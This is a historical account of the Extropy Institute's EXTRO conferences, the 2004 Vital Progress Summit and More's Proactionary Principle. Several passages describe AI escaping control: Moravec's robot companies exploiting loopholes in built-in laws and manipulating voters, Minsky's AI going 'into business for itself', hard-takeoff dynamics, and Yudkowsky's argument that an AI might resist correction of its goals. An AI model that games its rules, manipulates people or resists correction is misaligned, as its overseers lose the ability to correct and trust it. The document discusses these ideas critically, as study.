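# Max More's EXTRO conferences, the Vital Progress Summit and the closure of the Extropy Institute

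## The Extropy Institute and its first two conferences, 1994 and 1995

The Extropy Institute was a Californian non-profit that promoted transhumanism, the view that people should use science and technology to overcome the limits of human biology. Max More, a British-born philosopher, and Tom W. Bell, a lawyer, founded it in the early 1990s. Between 1994 and 2001 it ran five EXTRO conferences, where roboticists, biologists, programmers and enthusiastic amateurs talked about machine intelligence, life extension, genetics and cryptography. An online summit followed in 2004, and the Institute closed in 2006.

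More grew up in Bristol as Max O'Connor and studied at Oxford in the mid-1980s. While there he became the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, an American cryonics organisation that freezes people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. He then moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate and met Bell, who wrote as T.O. Morrow. In 1988 the two started a journal, *Extropy*. *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000), a critical essay by an AI researcher who knew several members, reports that the first issue ran to 50 copies. An email list followed in 1991 and became the group's main meeting place.

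Bell coined the word "extropy" as a counterpart to entropy, the measure of disorder in physics. In the anthology *The Transhumanist Reader* (edited by More and Vita-More, 2013), More defines it as the extent of a system's "intelligence, functional order, vitality, and capacity and drive for improvement". Extropy can't be measured, and in the Extropy Institute's *Principles of Extropy*, More describes it as a metaphor for whatever helps people flourish and warns readers not to take it for a real force.

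In a 1990 essay, More defined transhumanism as philosophies that seek to continue the evolution of intelligent life beyond its present human form. In his account, humanists rely on education and culture to improve people, while transhumanists would also alter the body and the brain. Someone who had changed far enough and no longer aged would be "posthuman".

A third term, the singularity, means a predicted break in history caused by greater-than-human intelligence. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam described a conversation with John von Neumann about technical progress accelerating towards a point after which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue. In 1965 the statistician I.J. Good argued that AI would lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines. Participants at the later conferences regularly argued about how fast this might happen.

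More set down the group's outlook in a list of Extropian Principles, which he kept revising. The August 1992 version, which the Lifeboat Foundation has reposted, opens with "Boundless Expansion" and includes "personal power" among the things to seek. In *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998), the opening principle is "Perpetual Progress" and "effectiveness" has replaced power. More asks readers of the 1998 version to pursue an indefinite lifespan, follow research on aging, experiment on themselves with anything from meditation to neurochemical enhancers, take responsibility for the results, and improve other people only by example and argument.

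More opposes "coercive central control by self-proclaimed experts" and prefers exchange to compulsion, though he sees government as a possible means to progress and accepts many kinds of open society. Goertzel thought the members went further, and that the vast majority wanted to abolish all or nearly all government. More wrote in 2013 that many and perhaps most transhumanists of the period were broadly libertarian. Both men are giving their impressions, and neither cites a survey.

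### EXTRO 1, Sunnyvale

The first conference took place at the Sheraton in Sunnyvale on the weekend of 30 April to 1 May 1994, according to *PARTY*, an invitation that Whitaker (1994) sent out on 29 April. Extropy Institute's *Extro Conferences* page gives the dates as 20 April to 1 May, almost certainly a misprint. Whitaker also posted the invitation to the cypherpunks, programmers who promoted strong encryption to protect privacy, and welcomed them as "fellow travellers".

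The programme had the same mixture. Bell spoke on why anyone should respect the law, Chris Heward on the endocrinology of aging, Simon Levy on a neural-network simulator, and the cryptographer Ralph Merkle on cryonics and cryptography. In "Five Things You Can Do to Fight Entropy Now", Romana Machado, a software engineer at Apple, advised people to look after their minds and their bodies, plan their finances, learn to defend themselves, and get a cryonics contract.

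Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the keynote. Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, had set out the argument at length the previous June, and the conference proceedings include *The age of robots* (1994) with the same abstract. He begins by noting that computers were already among the world's top hundred chess players, yet early robots had needed hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and in 1993 roboticists could still build only an unreliable machine for moving the chess pieces. He argues that animals have had hundreds of millions of years to evolve to see and move well, whereas abstract reasoning is perhaps a hundred thousand years old, so the brain does it badly and machines can match it with little computing power.

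To put a number on the harder part, Moravec compared the circuits in the retina that detect edges and motion with computer-vision programs that do similar work. Matching a retina, he estimated, takes a billion computations a second. Extrapolating to the whole brain gave ten trillion. Machine calculation had been improving a thousandfold every twenty years, so the hardware would catch up in less than fifty. The software would come from building robots that retraced the evolution of animal minds, and he gave each stage a decade. (MIPS are millions of instructions per second.)

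| Expected | Computing power | Comparable mind | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | 1,000 MIPS | Reptile | General-purpose perception, handling and movement |
| 2010–2020 | 30,000 MIPS | Mammal | Learning from its own successes and failures |
| 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 MIPS | Primate | Simulating the world around it |
| 2030–2040 | 3,000,000 MIPS | Human | Reasoning about that simulation |

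The last figure looks like a mistake. Each earlier step multiplies the power by about thirty, but this one multiplies it by only three, which leaves the human-class robot with less power than Moravec's own estimate for a brain.

In each decade, factory supercomputers do some job for the robots, which ten years later have enough onboard computing power to do it themselves. If a kitchen counter is too cramped for a task, the reptile-class robot fails, and its owner must change the kitchen or find new software. The mammal-class robot makes false starts but usually finds a way. The primate-class robot rehearses in simulation first and will probably succeed on its first physical attempt. The human-class robot also uses its simulation to understand language, so when someone mentions that the bath is running, it foresees the overflow and goes to turn off the tap. It can also carry out an order such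 as "make a smarter robot", after which the machines design their own successors.

Much of the paper is about what happens to people in the meantime. Robots take over so much paid work that wages can no longer support anyone, and Moravec proposes to tax the robot industries and lower the pension age "towards birth". Voters keep control by building corporate law into the companies' motives, an elaborate version of Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics. Moravec concedes that the companies may find "creative interpretations of the laws", so the laws will need a period of tuning. He also concedes that a rogue with superhuman intelligence could still appear, in which case law-abiding companies would withhold services from it or use force. People who want to enhance themselves beyond broad human bounds must give up the vote and leave Earth, and they receive a severance payment. In space, superintelligence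 grows unchecked, and an entity that falls behind its neighbours is likely to be eaten.

The weak point in this scheme is the electorate. Moravec expects companies competing for customers to build detailed models of human psychology and to steer people "like adults redirecting toddlers". Those people are also the voters who write the laws, and he does not explain what would stop the companies from steering their votes. By 2000, in *Robots*, Moravec had postponed his predicted date for the universal robot to about 2020 and expected a self-directed vacuum cleaner around 2010.

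More's own talk, "Pancritical Rationalism: An Extropic Metacontext for Memetic Progress", dealt with how people should hold their beliefs. ("Memetic" refers to memes, ideas that spread and compete much as genes do.) He took his position from the philosopher W.W. Bartley, who built on Karl Popper. A rationalist who demands a justification for every belief must also justify that demand. The justification either needs a further one, becomes circular, or stops at something the rationalist accepts on trust, in which case a religious believer can fairly reply that both of them rest on faith. Bartley's solution is to stop asking for justification. In his view, no belief has foundations, and people instead make conjectures and criticise them. A belief, including pancritical rationalism itself, is worth holding for as long as it survives criticism.

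Members of the email list argued about this for years. Houston (1997), in *Re: RELIGION: The meaning of Life*, objected that reason had become the new authority, since only reason may criticise reason. More (1997), replying under the same title, said this was a spiral rather than a circle, because reason is a procedure that people can apply to itself and improve, as Houston was doing by objecting. He added that science may reach the truth without anyone being sure that it has. Caloric theory, which treated heat as a substance, explained it well for years but turned out to be wrong.

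A harder objection came from Fabulich (2000), in *Re: PHIL: Justificationalism*. More had suggested tests for beliefs, including agreement with the senses, simplicity and consistency. Fabulich imagined one of Galileo's opponents, a cardinal, who says that his belief in a motionless Earth has withstood all *valid* criticism, because criticism that ignores Scripture isn't valid. The obvious reply is that the cardinal never opened Scripture itself to criticism, but Fabulich answers that a fanatic can make the same complaint about the rationalist's logic. More's reply to Houston does not resolve this objection. People who disagree about what counts as criticism can settle little by being open to it, and a pancritical rationalist has to argue for the tests case by case.

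The talk clearly applied to the Extropians themselves, who had a written creed, their own handshake and a taste for invented surnames. They had reason to hold a panel called "Warding Off Dogmatization", which More joined with Reilly Jones, Dave Krieger, Keith Henson and Derek Zahn. More does seem to have been sincere about avoiding dogma. A 1996 list post, *Re: The Extropian Principles*, apparently his, allows that someone could reject pancritical rationalism altogether and still be an Extropian, even a follower of Ayn Rand who derives knowledge from axioms. Interviewed for Telepolis' *New Enlightenment*, he praised Nietzsche's Zarathustra for asking his followers why they did not pluck at his wreath.

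### The view from the *Observer*

The British reporter McClellan (1995) visited the Los Angeles members between the two conferences. His *Observer* cover story of 26 March, *The Tomorrow People*, describes a Sunday in a Culver City apartment where they discussed how to keep the Institute going. It had about 360 paid-up members, and another 500 people followed the mailing list. The line above the article calls the Extropians a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult", but McClellan does not use the word "cult" in the piece itself, where he uses "science faction" instead.

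He complained that Extropians never consider what could go wrong. Their plan for a cable news channel that would report only advances reminded him of Soviet tractor-production bulletins, and their philosophy struck him as "almost a parody of the American Dream". He put his doubts to More, who answered calmly. More told him that the ideas needed no new physics and that Extropians just followed a chain of reasoning further than most people do. He said that they knew there might be problems, and that they were not elitists, since the benefits would trickle down to everyone in the long run. To deal with pollution, More wanted the air and the oceans to be privately owned, arguing that anybody can foul an unowned resource without paying for it.

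The reply about physics addresses whether these things could happen, but not who would get them. More's case for owning the air has the same gap, since it gives somebody a reason to keep the air clean but doesn't address people who cannot afford to breathe it. Goertzel raised this problem five years later. He thought the trickle-down claim was plausible but wrong, and noticed how little Extropians wrote about it. He also quoted Moravec telling the writer Mark Dery in 1993 that people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". Yet that same year Moravec was writing at length about how to pension off the whole human race. Goertzel supposed that Moravec had been playing devil's advocate with Dery, and the keynote text somewhat supports that reading.

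McClellan's article was fairer to the group than its headline. He reported that scientists in respectable American laboratories were discussing the same ideas, and he thought the Extropian future sounded more fun than the 500 television channels Bill Gates was offering.

### EXTRO 2, Santa Monica

The second conference met at the Miramar Sheraton in Santa Monica on 17 and 18 June 1995. Reilly Jones gave a history of extropic thought, the futurist FM-2030 spoke on becoming immortal, and other talks covered melatonin, patents and how to resist unjust authority. One panel discussed the Extropians' virtual community and the future of the Net. Another presented a World Wide Web version of idea futures, a scheme associated with the economist Robin Hanson. Traders buy and sell claims that pay out if, say, a scientific prediction comes true, and the price shows how likely the traders think it is.

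Marvin Minsky, co-founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the keynote, "Why Freud Was the First Good AI Theorist". More and Vita-More reprint it as a loose and opinionated transcript. Minsky gave Freud this credit for abandoning the idea of a single self running things from inside the head. In Freud's model, a person has instinctive drives, learned values that restrict how to act on them, and common-sense reasoning that works between the two. Minsky thought psychologists had ignored this lesson out of "physics envy", a wish to explain the mind by one simple principle even though the brain contains some 400 different pieces of machinery.

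Minsky's main example is understanding. A schoolboy who has memorised the sentence "The Nile is the longest river" can repeat it, but cannot answer when the teacher asks which river is longest, because he has the fact in only one form. People know a chair in a dozen ways, such as a shape, a structure that bears weight, something of the right height for their legs, and a thing they stub a toe on in the dark. Minsky proposes that the brain runs several such representations at once. Every second or two one of them breaks down, and the others carry on while it recovers. In his view, "understanding" is only a name for this arrangement.

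Minsky used the idea against John Searle, the philosopher who argued that a computer could translate Chinese without understanding any, because neither its processor nor its database understands Chinese. Minsky said this was like denying that cars exist because a car is only wheels and a motor. Searle had already answered this objection in 1980 by imagining a man who memorises the entire rulebook and still knows no Chinese, but Minsky did not address that answer. To explain consciousness, Minsky described how he would plan to change a bulb in the chandelier. He imagined a chair on a table, saw that he would not reach, imagined a second table underneath, and compared the two plans. To compare them, some part of the brain must store what another part was thinking a moment earlier. He suggested that most of what people call consciousness consists of such records.

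He thought AI had stalled because each researcher picked one way of representing knowledge and stuck to it. He counted neural networks among the "bad fads" because, although they learn to recognise patterns, their knowledge sits in numerical coefficients that the system cannot reason about. This was a poor forecast, since the language models of the 2020s are neural networks. But he was right that knowledge is hard to read out of the coefficients, and researchers are still working on that problem.

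Near the end, Minsky predicted that smart robots would work for free, "because they are smart and you've arranged their goals for them". But he then asked how to build a system clever enough to think of new things that never feels inclined "to go into business for itself". Moravec had proposed built-in laws and a period of tuning, but Minsky offered no solution and went on to wonder how anyone would control the Extropians.

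## Superintelligence and biotechnology at EXTRO 3, 4 and 5, 1997 to 2001

Minsky came back two years later, at EXTRO 3, to chair a panel on how suddenly such machines would arrive. The conference met at the Doubletree Hotel in San Jose on 9 and 10 August 1997, with one day on the future of the body and brain and another on computers, communications and the economy. In June, More had said in *EXTRO conference on the future* (1997) that he expected over 200 people.

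The keynote speaker was Eric Drexler, whose 1986 book *Engines of Creation* had made the case for molecular nanotechnology, machines that would build things atom by atom. The programme on Extropy Institute's *Conferences & Summits* page lists his talk as "How to be Cautious and Conservative". Reynolds (1997), an English salesman, wrote up the weekend for the email list in *EXTRO-3* and mainly remembered Drexler's pitch for cryonics. Drexler seems to have used a familiar two-by-two table, in which you die unless you sign up and cryonics works.

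Reynolds wasn't persuaded, because the table leaves out the price. He thought the same money would buy more years of life if he spent it on a safer car, better food and time off work to exercise, and he might live long enough for cryonics to improve. This is a fair objection, since the table only shows that cryonics is worth having if it is free. But Reynolds was multiplying the years gained by the chance of gaining them, and by the same method an Extropian who expects revival to bring thousands of years could sign up even if the chance were tiny. Drexler and Minsky both announced at the conference that they had made their cryonics arrangements, which delighted More. *My EXTRO 3 perspective* (Bishop, 1997) reports that their friends had been prodding them for years.

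More (1997) announced the AI panel in April as "AI: Speed of Development". By June its title was "AI Onset: Continuity or Singularity?", and the panelists were Carl Feynman, Robin Hanson, Ralph Merkle, Peter Voss and Minsky. Reynolds covered it in a paragraph headed "AI Researchers Make No Progress (again)". Minsky argued that the singularity would come once a machine could design a better machine of its own kind faster than people could. Hanson disagreed, but Reynolds doesn't give his reasons. Merkle proposed to solve the problem with nanotechnology, and Reynolds couldn't tell whether he was joking. Reynolds thought the point Minsky described must be close, because computers already did much of the work of designing computers.

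Some of the less famous speakers' ideas have aged well. Alexander Chislenko, a programmer, warned that flying robots are easier to build than ground robots, and that anonymous attackers might soon use them to shoot people. Anders Sandberg, a young Swedish neuroscientist, had a word processor that suggested what to write next from a database of his old correspondence. Gregory Stock spoke on engineering the human germline, the genes that people pass on to their children. He reported that most Thais would use the technology to enhance their children and that most Americans opposed it.

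### The 1998 exchange on Vinge's singularity

Hanson, an economist, set out his disagreement in writing the following year. The idea in dispute came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) had told a NASA symposium that technology would soon create entities more intelligent than people, and compared this to the rise of human life on Earth. Hanson invited 34 people to criticise the idea, and thirteen did, including More, Sandberg, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the 18-year-old Eliezer Yudkowsky. Vinge replied to them, and two weeks of open argument followed on the Extropians' list that September. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson leaves readers to judge how well the discussion went.

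Vinge had written that the world after the singularity would be unknowable, since people would understand their successors about as well as goldfish understand people. Hanson answered that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly, whereas people can, and already have sciences of mind that apply to minds unlike their own. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. He had also begun to take seriously the idea of a superhuman with conscious thought no deeper than a person's but extraordinarily good intuition underneath it. On reflection, he claimed only that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable". Hanson (1998) accepted this weaker wording in *Singularity* and turned to timing.

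Hanson's main point about timing was that people make the easy improvements first. Engineers had been getting better design software for decades, but chips had not improved any faster, because the design problems had also got harder. Max More doubted that human-level AI would quickly lead to a superintelligence. He pointed out that many human-level minds already exist and haven't created one. Even a superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and companies, so he expected a surge in progress but no sudden break.

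In his best reply to More, Vinge argued against his own position. He imagined an essayist of 2050 explaining why AI had never worked. The explanation was "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power, so exponential progress in chips yields slow, steady gains in what they can do. If engineers went on specifying every step of their large systems, Vinge would bet on Murphy. If they turned to non-deterministic, biological methods, he thought the singularity was probably coming, and that in ten or fifteen years people might describe the most powerful systems in animal terms. Fourteen years later a neural network won the main contest in image recognition by a wide margin, and the field adopted neural networks. Vinge had judged this much better than Minsky, who had called neural networks a bad fad.

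### EXTRO 4, Berkeley

The fourth conference, on 7 and 8 August 1999, was devoted to biotechnology. More wanted speakers from outside the usual circle and got several. In *Extro 4/Biotech Futures*, More (1999) listed Judith Campisi, Calvin Harley and Cynthia Kenyon. Campisi, who studied aging and cancer at the Berkeley national laboratory, spoke on why cells stop dividing. Harley, of the biotechnology company Geron, spoke on stem cells and telomerase, an enzyme that lets cells keep dividing. Kenyon, who had greatly extended the lives of roundworms by altering their genes, spoke on the hormones that control aging in worms.

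The sessions were meant to set opposing views against each other. Three weeks before the conference, More (1999), in *Extro 4*, was still looking for "a Rifkinite", a follower of the biotechnology critic Jeremy Rifkin, to debate gene patents with the lawyer Kate Murashige. The Institute's programme pairs her with Tom Bell, the Institute's co-founder. One attendee found a few of the Saturday seminars "slightly alienating in their specialization" but, if anything, preferred EXTRO 4 to EXTRO 3. Wired News covered the conference but left out the wilder talks, including Robert Bradbury's on nanobots. Bradbury (1999), in *Extropy Institute in the News*, wasn't sure whether to be pleased, but thought the group was "slowly becoming more mainstream".

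More's own address goes by three names. The Institute's page lists his keynote as "Utopias, Dystopias, and Extropy", but soon after the conference More called it "The Ultrahuman Revolution: Amendments to the Human Constitution". In *A Letter to Mother Nature*, More (2009) recalled reading that letter at the conference ten years earlier. In it, he politely thanks Mother Nature but complains that she has done a poor job in many ways, making people age and die just as they begin to be wise. He then lists seven amendments, under which humans will end aging, widen their senses, improve their memory and intelligence, add a "metabrain" to help govern their emotions, take charge of their genes, reshape their motives "cautiously yet boldly", and stop relying on biology alone. They also reserve the right to amend themselves again.

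After the talk, More told the email list that he wanted to replace "posthuman" with "ultrahuman", because the changes would refine humanity and build on its best qualities. He replied to the objection that such changes are unnatural by saying that changing nature is central to human nature. This answers the usual form of the objection, but it would defend bad changes equally well, so More still needed his other argument, that these particular changes are improvements. The sixth amendment makes this harder to show, because people who have altered their motives will judge the result by their new motives.

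Vinge also spoke, under the title "The Near and the Far". More (1999), in *Extro 4/BIOTECH FUTURES*, had announced that Vinge and the novelist Greg Bear would think about "the implications of greatly extended lives". Vinge had touched on this in his replies the year before. He could imagine living for a thousand years, or even ten thousand, but he thought that to live for a million or a billion he would have to become something much greater than himself. In his view, immortality therefore raised many of the same problems as superintelligence. He had no objection to that, but said the goal was "not quite what it might have seemed in the past".

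### EXTRO 5, San Jose

By the fifth conference, on 15 to 17 June 2001, the Institute felt under attack. The conference introduction quotes hostile remarks by Prince Charles, bioethicists and others, and calls the event part of "a cultural counter-offensive". Ronald Bailey's article for Reason, *Live from Extro-5*, put attendance at about 150. Bailey was a sympathetic observer and also sat on the closing panel about opponents of technology.

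Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and software entrepreneur, opened the conference on the Friday night. The organisers had first booked him for a video link, but in April Russell (2001), in *Extro-5*, announced that he would come in person. The recording of Kurzweil (2001), in *The Singularity Is Near*, lasts about two and a half hours. He was previewing a book of the same name, and he said the 21st century would bring more technological progress than all of history so far. Bailey noted four dated predictions:

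- By 2010, people would be online all day and all night through fast connections available everywhere.
- By 2020, enough computing power to emulate a human brain would cost about $1,000.
- By 2030, tiny devices in the bloodstream would scan living brains in detail, connect them wirelessly to outside resources, and expand human intelligence a millionfold or more.
- By 2040, the non-biological part of a person's thinking would matter far more than the biological part.

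The first was roughly right for people in rich countries, who by 2010 had broadband at home and often a smartphone, though well under half the world's population used the internet. Whether the second was right depends on how much computation a brain does. A $700 graphics card of 2020 could do about thirty trillion calculations a second, three times what Moravec thought a brain needed. Kurzweil's estimate in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) was twenty million billion, several hundred times more than the card could do. An emulation also needs a detailed map of the brain. In 2024, publishing the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain was a major achievement, and that brain has about 140,000 neurons, compared with 86 billion in a human's.

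The dates given in the other two predictions have not arrived. Some patients have wireless brain implants, but doctors have to insert them, and the devices record from a small part of the brain.

Much of the audience had come wanting an answer to Bill Joy, the chief scientist at Sun Microsystems. In a long essay for *Wired* in 2000, Joy had argued that biotechnology, nanotechnology and robotics were too dangerous to develop. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large installations, but Joy feared that these new technologies would need little more than knowledge. Their products could also copy themselves, so a small group or a single accident might do enormous harm. He wanted people to "relinquish" the most dangerous research.

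Kurzweil, who often debated Joy, told the audience that he had once opened a debate with a fake press release in which Sun promised to stop improving its computers to avoid destroying the human race. He argued that nobody can keep the good technologies and give up the dangerous ones, because "they are the same ones". The methods that might cure cancer can also make a pathogen. He expected people to build defences, as they had against computer viruses, which experts had once said would make networks unusable. If society could contain computer viruses with a relaxed effort, he thought, it would do much better against something that might kill everyone.

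The first half of this argument works against a ban on whole fields but is weaker against narrower limits, because a government can allow cancer research and still forbid anyone to make smallpox more contagious. Computer viruses did repairable damage, so people could get by with a relaxed defence. They lost some files, installed a patch and carried on, and the antivirus companies learned from each outbreak, but a defence against an engineered plague may have to work the first time.

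Not everyone in these circles shared Kurzweil's confidence. Small Times' *Drexler Warns Terror Symposium* (2001) reports that Drexler called in December for people who understood both the promise and the peril of "extremely powerful, extremely dangerous technologies" to guide their development. At EXTRO 5, the security consultant Harvey Newstrom frightened Bailey by describing how companies, hackers and government agencies combined databases to profile people online. Newstrom predicted that more and more companies would install spyware on their customers' computers.

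Nick Szabo, another security consultant, described "smart contracts", which carry out their own terms so that neither side has to trust the other. His example was a car sold on credit, with a key that works only while the buyer keeps up the payments. Lenders have since fitted many cars with similar devices.

### Hard and soft takeoff

The Extropians agreed that superintelligence was coming but disagreed about how it would arrive. In a hard takeoff, a single computer that can improve itself very quickly becomes far more intelligent than people. In a soft takeoff, many systems improve gradually, most of them as aids to human thinking, and superintelligence emerges from all of them together.

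Yudkowsky had offered a simple illustration of the hard version, which Hanson put before the email list in 1998. Suppose that it takes two years to double the speed of computers, and that computers are now good enough to do the research. After the first doubling, the next one still needs two years of thinking, but the thinkers run twice as fast and finish in one year. The one after that takes six months, then three, and so on. The times add up:

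2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

On paper, the speed becomes infinite after four years. Yudkowsky meant this as an illustration of what happens when a technology improves the minds that are improving it, not as a forecast. He thought a real system would get smarter as well as faster.

The calculation assumes that every doubling is equally hard, and Hanson objected to this. If each doubling needs twice as much thinking as the last, it still takes the faster researchers two years. If the work grows faster than that, progress slows. A hard takeoff therefore requires the difficulty to grow more slowly than the researchers' speed, for long enough to leave everyone else behind. Hanson's evidence was that many more people had gone into computer research over the decades without shortening the doubling time. This is evidence against Yudkowsky's argument, but it isn't decisive, because adding people to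 a project is different from making each of them think a thousand times faster.

More's surge is a soft takeoff. A company gets a somewhat better system, its rivals soon copy or buy it, and people and institutions adapt before the next one arrives. No system gets so far ahead that the others stop mattering, and when a superhuman one appears, the economy is already full of capable machines and enhanced people. The panel "Convergent or Divergent Super-Intelligence", with More, Sandberg, Voss and the software developer Marc Stiegler, seems the natural place for this argument. The Institute lists it under both EXTRO 4 and EXTRO 5. It probably belongs to EXTRO 5, where Bailey heard Stiegler joke that a system would be superintelligent when it could teach California's politicians about supply and demand, because Stiegler appears on no other panel at that conference.

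The speed matters because in a soft takeoff people can find a fault in one system and correct it in the next, while in a hard takeoff the first system may be the only one that counts. Vinge expected a fast transition but wrote that a slow one would be "ever so much safer". He most feared a hard takeoff during an arms race between two states, each convinced that the first to reach superintelligence would win for good. They would spy on each other and take increasing risks in the final hours, and he thought this could cause extinction. A soft takeoff has its own dangers. In Moravec's future, which Vinge counted as a soft takeoff, people end up as pensioners of companies that can manipulate them.

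### "Ensuring Friendly Super-Intelligence"

On the Saturday, Yudkowsky, Sandberg, Michael Korns and John Smart discussed how to make a superintelligence that would be good for people. Sandberg defined friendliness as "the production of human-benefiting, non-human harming actions". Yudkowsky worked for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, one of the conference's five sponsors, which he had co-founded the year before. The institute had drawn up guidelines for designing a friendly AI, and on the day the conference opened Yudkowsky published the long argument behind them, *Creating Friendly AI*. He and Sandberg were still debating AI with More and Vita-More a quarter of a century later, according to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026).

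He had changed his mind since the exchange with Vinge. In 1998 he had written that his first allegiance was to the singularity, not humanity. At the time he thought giving an AI arbitrary goals was a terrible idea, and he trusted a superintelligence to work out for itself what was truly good. Vinge found this view attractive but distrusted it, noting that many successful ideologies had described their cause as both good and inevitable. Bostrom had argued in the same exchange that a superintelligence would have no reason to rebel against its goals, however silly they were. Its only goal might be to turn the universe into park benches. On that view, whether it helps or harms people depends on the goals its designers give it.

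By 2001 Yudkowsky had accepted that the designers must do this work. In his design, friendliness is the AI's only ultimate goal. The AI pursues everything else, including its own survival and improvement, only as a means to that goal, so it has no separate aims that could conflict with people's interests. Because the programmers may describe friendliness badly, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat their description as evidence of what they meant. If they leave out something important and later try to add it, an AI that takes the first description as final has a reason to resist, because the correction would make it worse at achieving its present goal, whereas an AI that knows the description may be wrong has a reason to welcome the correction.

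The guidelines also included a "controlled ascent". If the AI began to improve unexpectedly fast, it would hold itself back until the programmers had checked its goals. This precaution against a hard takeoff relied on the AI already being friendly enough to wait.

The same difficulty affects the whole design. An AI will correct its idea of friendliness only if it cares what the programmers meant, and the programmers have to get at least that much right at the start. Yudkowsky's design gave them more help than Moravec's built-in laws, because the AI would help find errors instead of looking for loopholes. But in 2001 neither he nor anyone else on the panel had a working system to test this on.

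## The Vital Progress Summit of 2004 and the Proactionary Principle

EXTRO 5 ended with a panel called "Overcoming Resistance from Bioconservatives and Technophobes". The panelists were Ronald Bailey, the novelist Greg Bear, the biologist Michael Rose, the artist Natasha Vita-More, and the lawyer Greg Burch, whom Extropy Institute's *Conferences & Summits* page lists as the "Luddite Tracker". They named groups they thought opposed technological progress, including Greenpeace and Jeremy Rifkin's foundation. Bear doubted that Americans would let anyone forbid them a long life and beautiful children.

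Bailey asked who had heard of the precautionary principle. He wrote in Reason that fewer than 10 of the roughly 150 people there raised a hand, which dismayed him. The precautionary principle is a family of rules for restricting an activity that may cause serious harm, even when nobody has proved the harm. Bailey said that under it, inventors would have to prove every new technology "safe", and regulators would have to approve it as "socially necessary", before anyone could sell it. His version is far stronger than the one in the UN's 1992 Rio Declaration, under which governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. During the panel, Vita-More launched the Progress Action Coalition, or Pro-Act, to bring together groups that favoured rapid progress.

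### The summit and *Beyond Therapy*

The Extropians gained a more prominent opponent in October 2003, when George W. Bush's advisory body, the President's Council on Bioethics, published *Beyond Therapy*, a long report on using medicine to improve healthy people. The council grouped the possible uses by the wishes behind them: better children, superior performance, ageless bodies and happy souls. It welcomed biotechnology for healing the sick, and said it was not condemning self-improvement either.

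The Council began with familiar worries about safety, fairness, access and freedom. On access, it conceded much of what More had told McClellan in 1995, that new products get cheaper and the poor may end up much better off than before, but it also feared a biologically improved "aristocracy". On freedom, it worried more about pressure from other parents than from governments. If most children took a drug for memory, a family that refused might look neglectful.

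But the Council considered these worries secondary. It compared people who demand equal access to something dehumanising to diners who complain that the food is contaminated and the portions are too small. Its main question was whether the improvements would be good to have even if they were safe and everyone could afford them. In answering this, it discussed respect for "the given", the dignity of human activity, identity, and what makes a full life. A mood drug, for example, might give people self-esteem without the deeds that normally earn it, and much longer lives might slow the renewal of society.

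The Institute called the report "ultraconservative" and responded with the Vital Progress Summit, an online discussion that ran from 15 to 29 February 2004. Vita-More, by then the Institute's president, chaired it. Keynote speakers wrote statements, "catalyst" participants debated them and added their own, and everyone else could comment. The Institute announced thirteen keynote speakers, including Kurzweil, Minsky, Bailey, More, the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey and the nanotechnology writer Robert Freitas. More later credited ten of them as keynote participants and thanked the other three, Minsky, Michael West and Lee Silver, for their support, so they probably wrote no statements.

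Nobody from the Council was on the list. More had sought an opponent for EXTRO 4, but this time the Institute seems to have known its conclusion in advance. On 14 February, the day before the discussion opened, Extropy Institute's *Artists for Smart Biotechnology! Press Release* (2004) promised a "ProActionary Statement" against both the report and the precautionary principle. In it, Vita-More said that nobody had the right to tell her to grow old "crippled or senile". Her objection is a good argument against a ban, but the Council had presented its report as a contribution to public debate.

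In *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit*, Kurzweil (2004) expected nanotechnology to be everywhere in about two decades. Tiny robots in the body would destroy germs, repair DNA and reverse aging, and cheap manufacturing would end poverty. He also warned that an ordinary college laboratory could already make a pathogen more dangerous than a nuclear weapon, and that nanobots that copied themselves without restraint would threaten everything, living or not. He called "unfriendly" AI "the most daunting challenge of all" because he considered intelligence the most powerful force in the universe.

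Kurzweil argued against two proposals for giving up technology. The environmentalist Bill McKibben wanted further progress to end. He compared technology to beer, saying that one is good and two may be better, but anyone who drinks eight will regret it. Kurzweil replied that technology could still relieve a great deal of suffering. Bill Joy wanted to give up whole fields. Kurzweil answered that nanotechnology has no centre to shut down, because miniaturisation everywhere is leading to it, and that a ban would drive the work underground and leave the expertise to terrorists. He again preferred defences, such as police nanobots or Ralph Merkle's "broadcast" design, in which a machine can copy itself only after fetching the instructions from a secure server.

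He sounded more worried than he had at EXTRO 5. He described the contest between defence and misuse as "quite clearly a race", and admitted that each protection works only up to a certain level of sophistication. He proposed no specific defence against unfriendly AI, the danger he ranked highest. The Council had mainly asked whether people would live better with the new technologies. His remark about suffering came closest to addressing that question, but otherwise he argued about whether people could survive them.

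The Institute had promised four things from the summit: a concise reply to the precautionary principle, a policy and values statement to counter *Beyond Therapy*, a collection of links to sympathetic organisations and journalists, and course materials for schools and colleges. The reply appeared as More's Proactionary Principle, but nothing suggests that the other three were produced. The Institute also announced on its website a second summit, scheduled for winter 2005, but gave no speakers or programme. The second summit probably never took place.

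### More's principle

In the 2004 draft, More, in *The Proactionary Principle*, starts from the claim that people's freedom to innovate is "highly valuable, even critical, to humanity". He gives seven rules, which in outline are:

1. Anyone who proposes to restrict a technology bears the burden of proof.
2. Judge risks by the available science, not by popular perception, and allow for common biases.
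3. Deal with known threats to health and the environment before hypothetical ones.
4. Treat natural and technological risks alike, and count a technology's benefits in full.
5. Estimate what people would lose by abandoning the technology, and the risks of whatever replaces it.
6. Consider restrictions only if the possible harm is significant in both probability and severity. Allow for people's ability to adapt, and keep any restriction in proportion.
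7. In choosing among restrictions, put people before other species, health before the environment, immediate threats before distant ones, more certain threats before less certain ones, and lasting damage before temporary damage.

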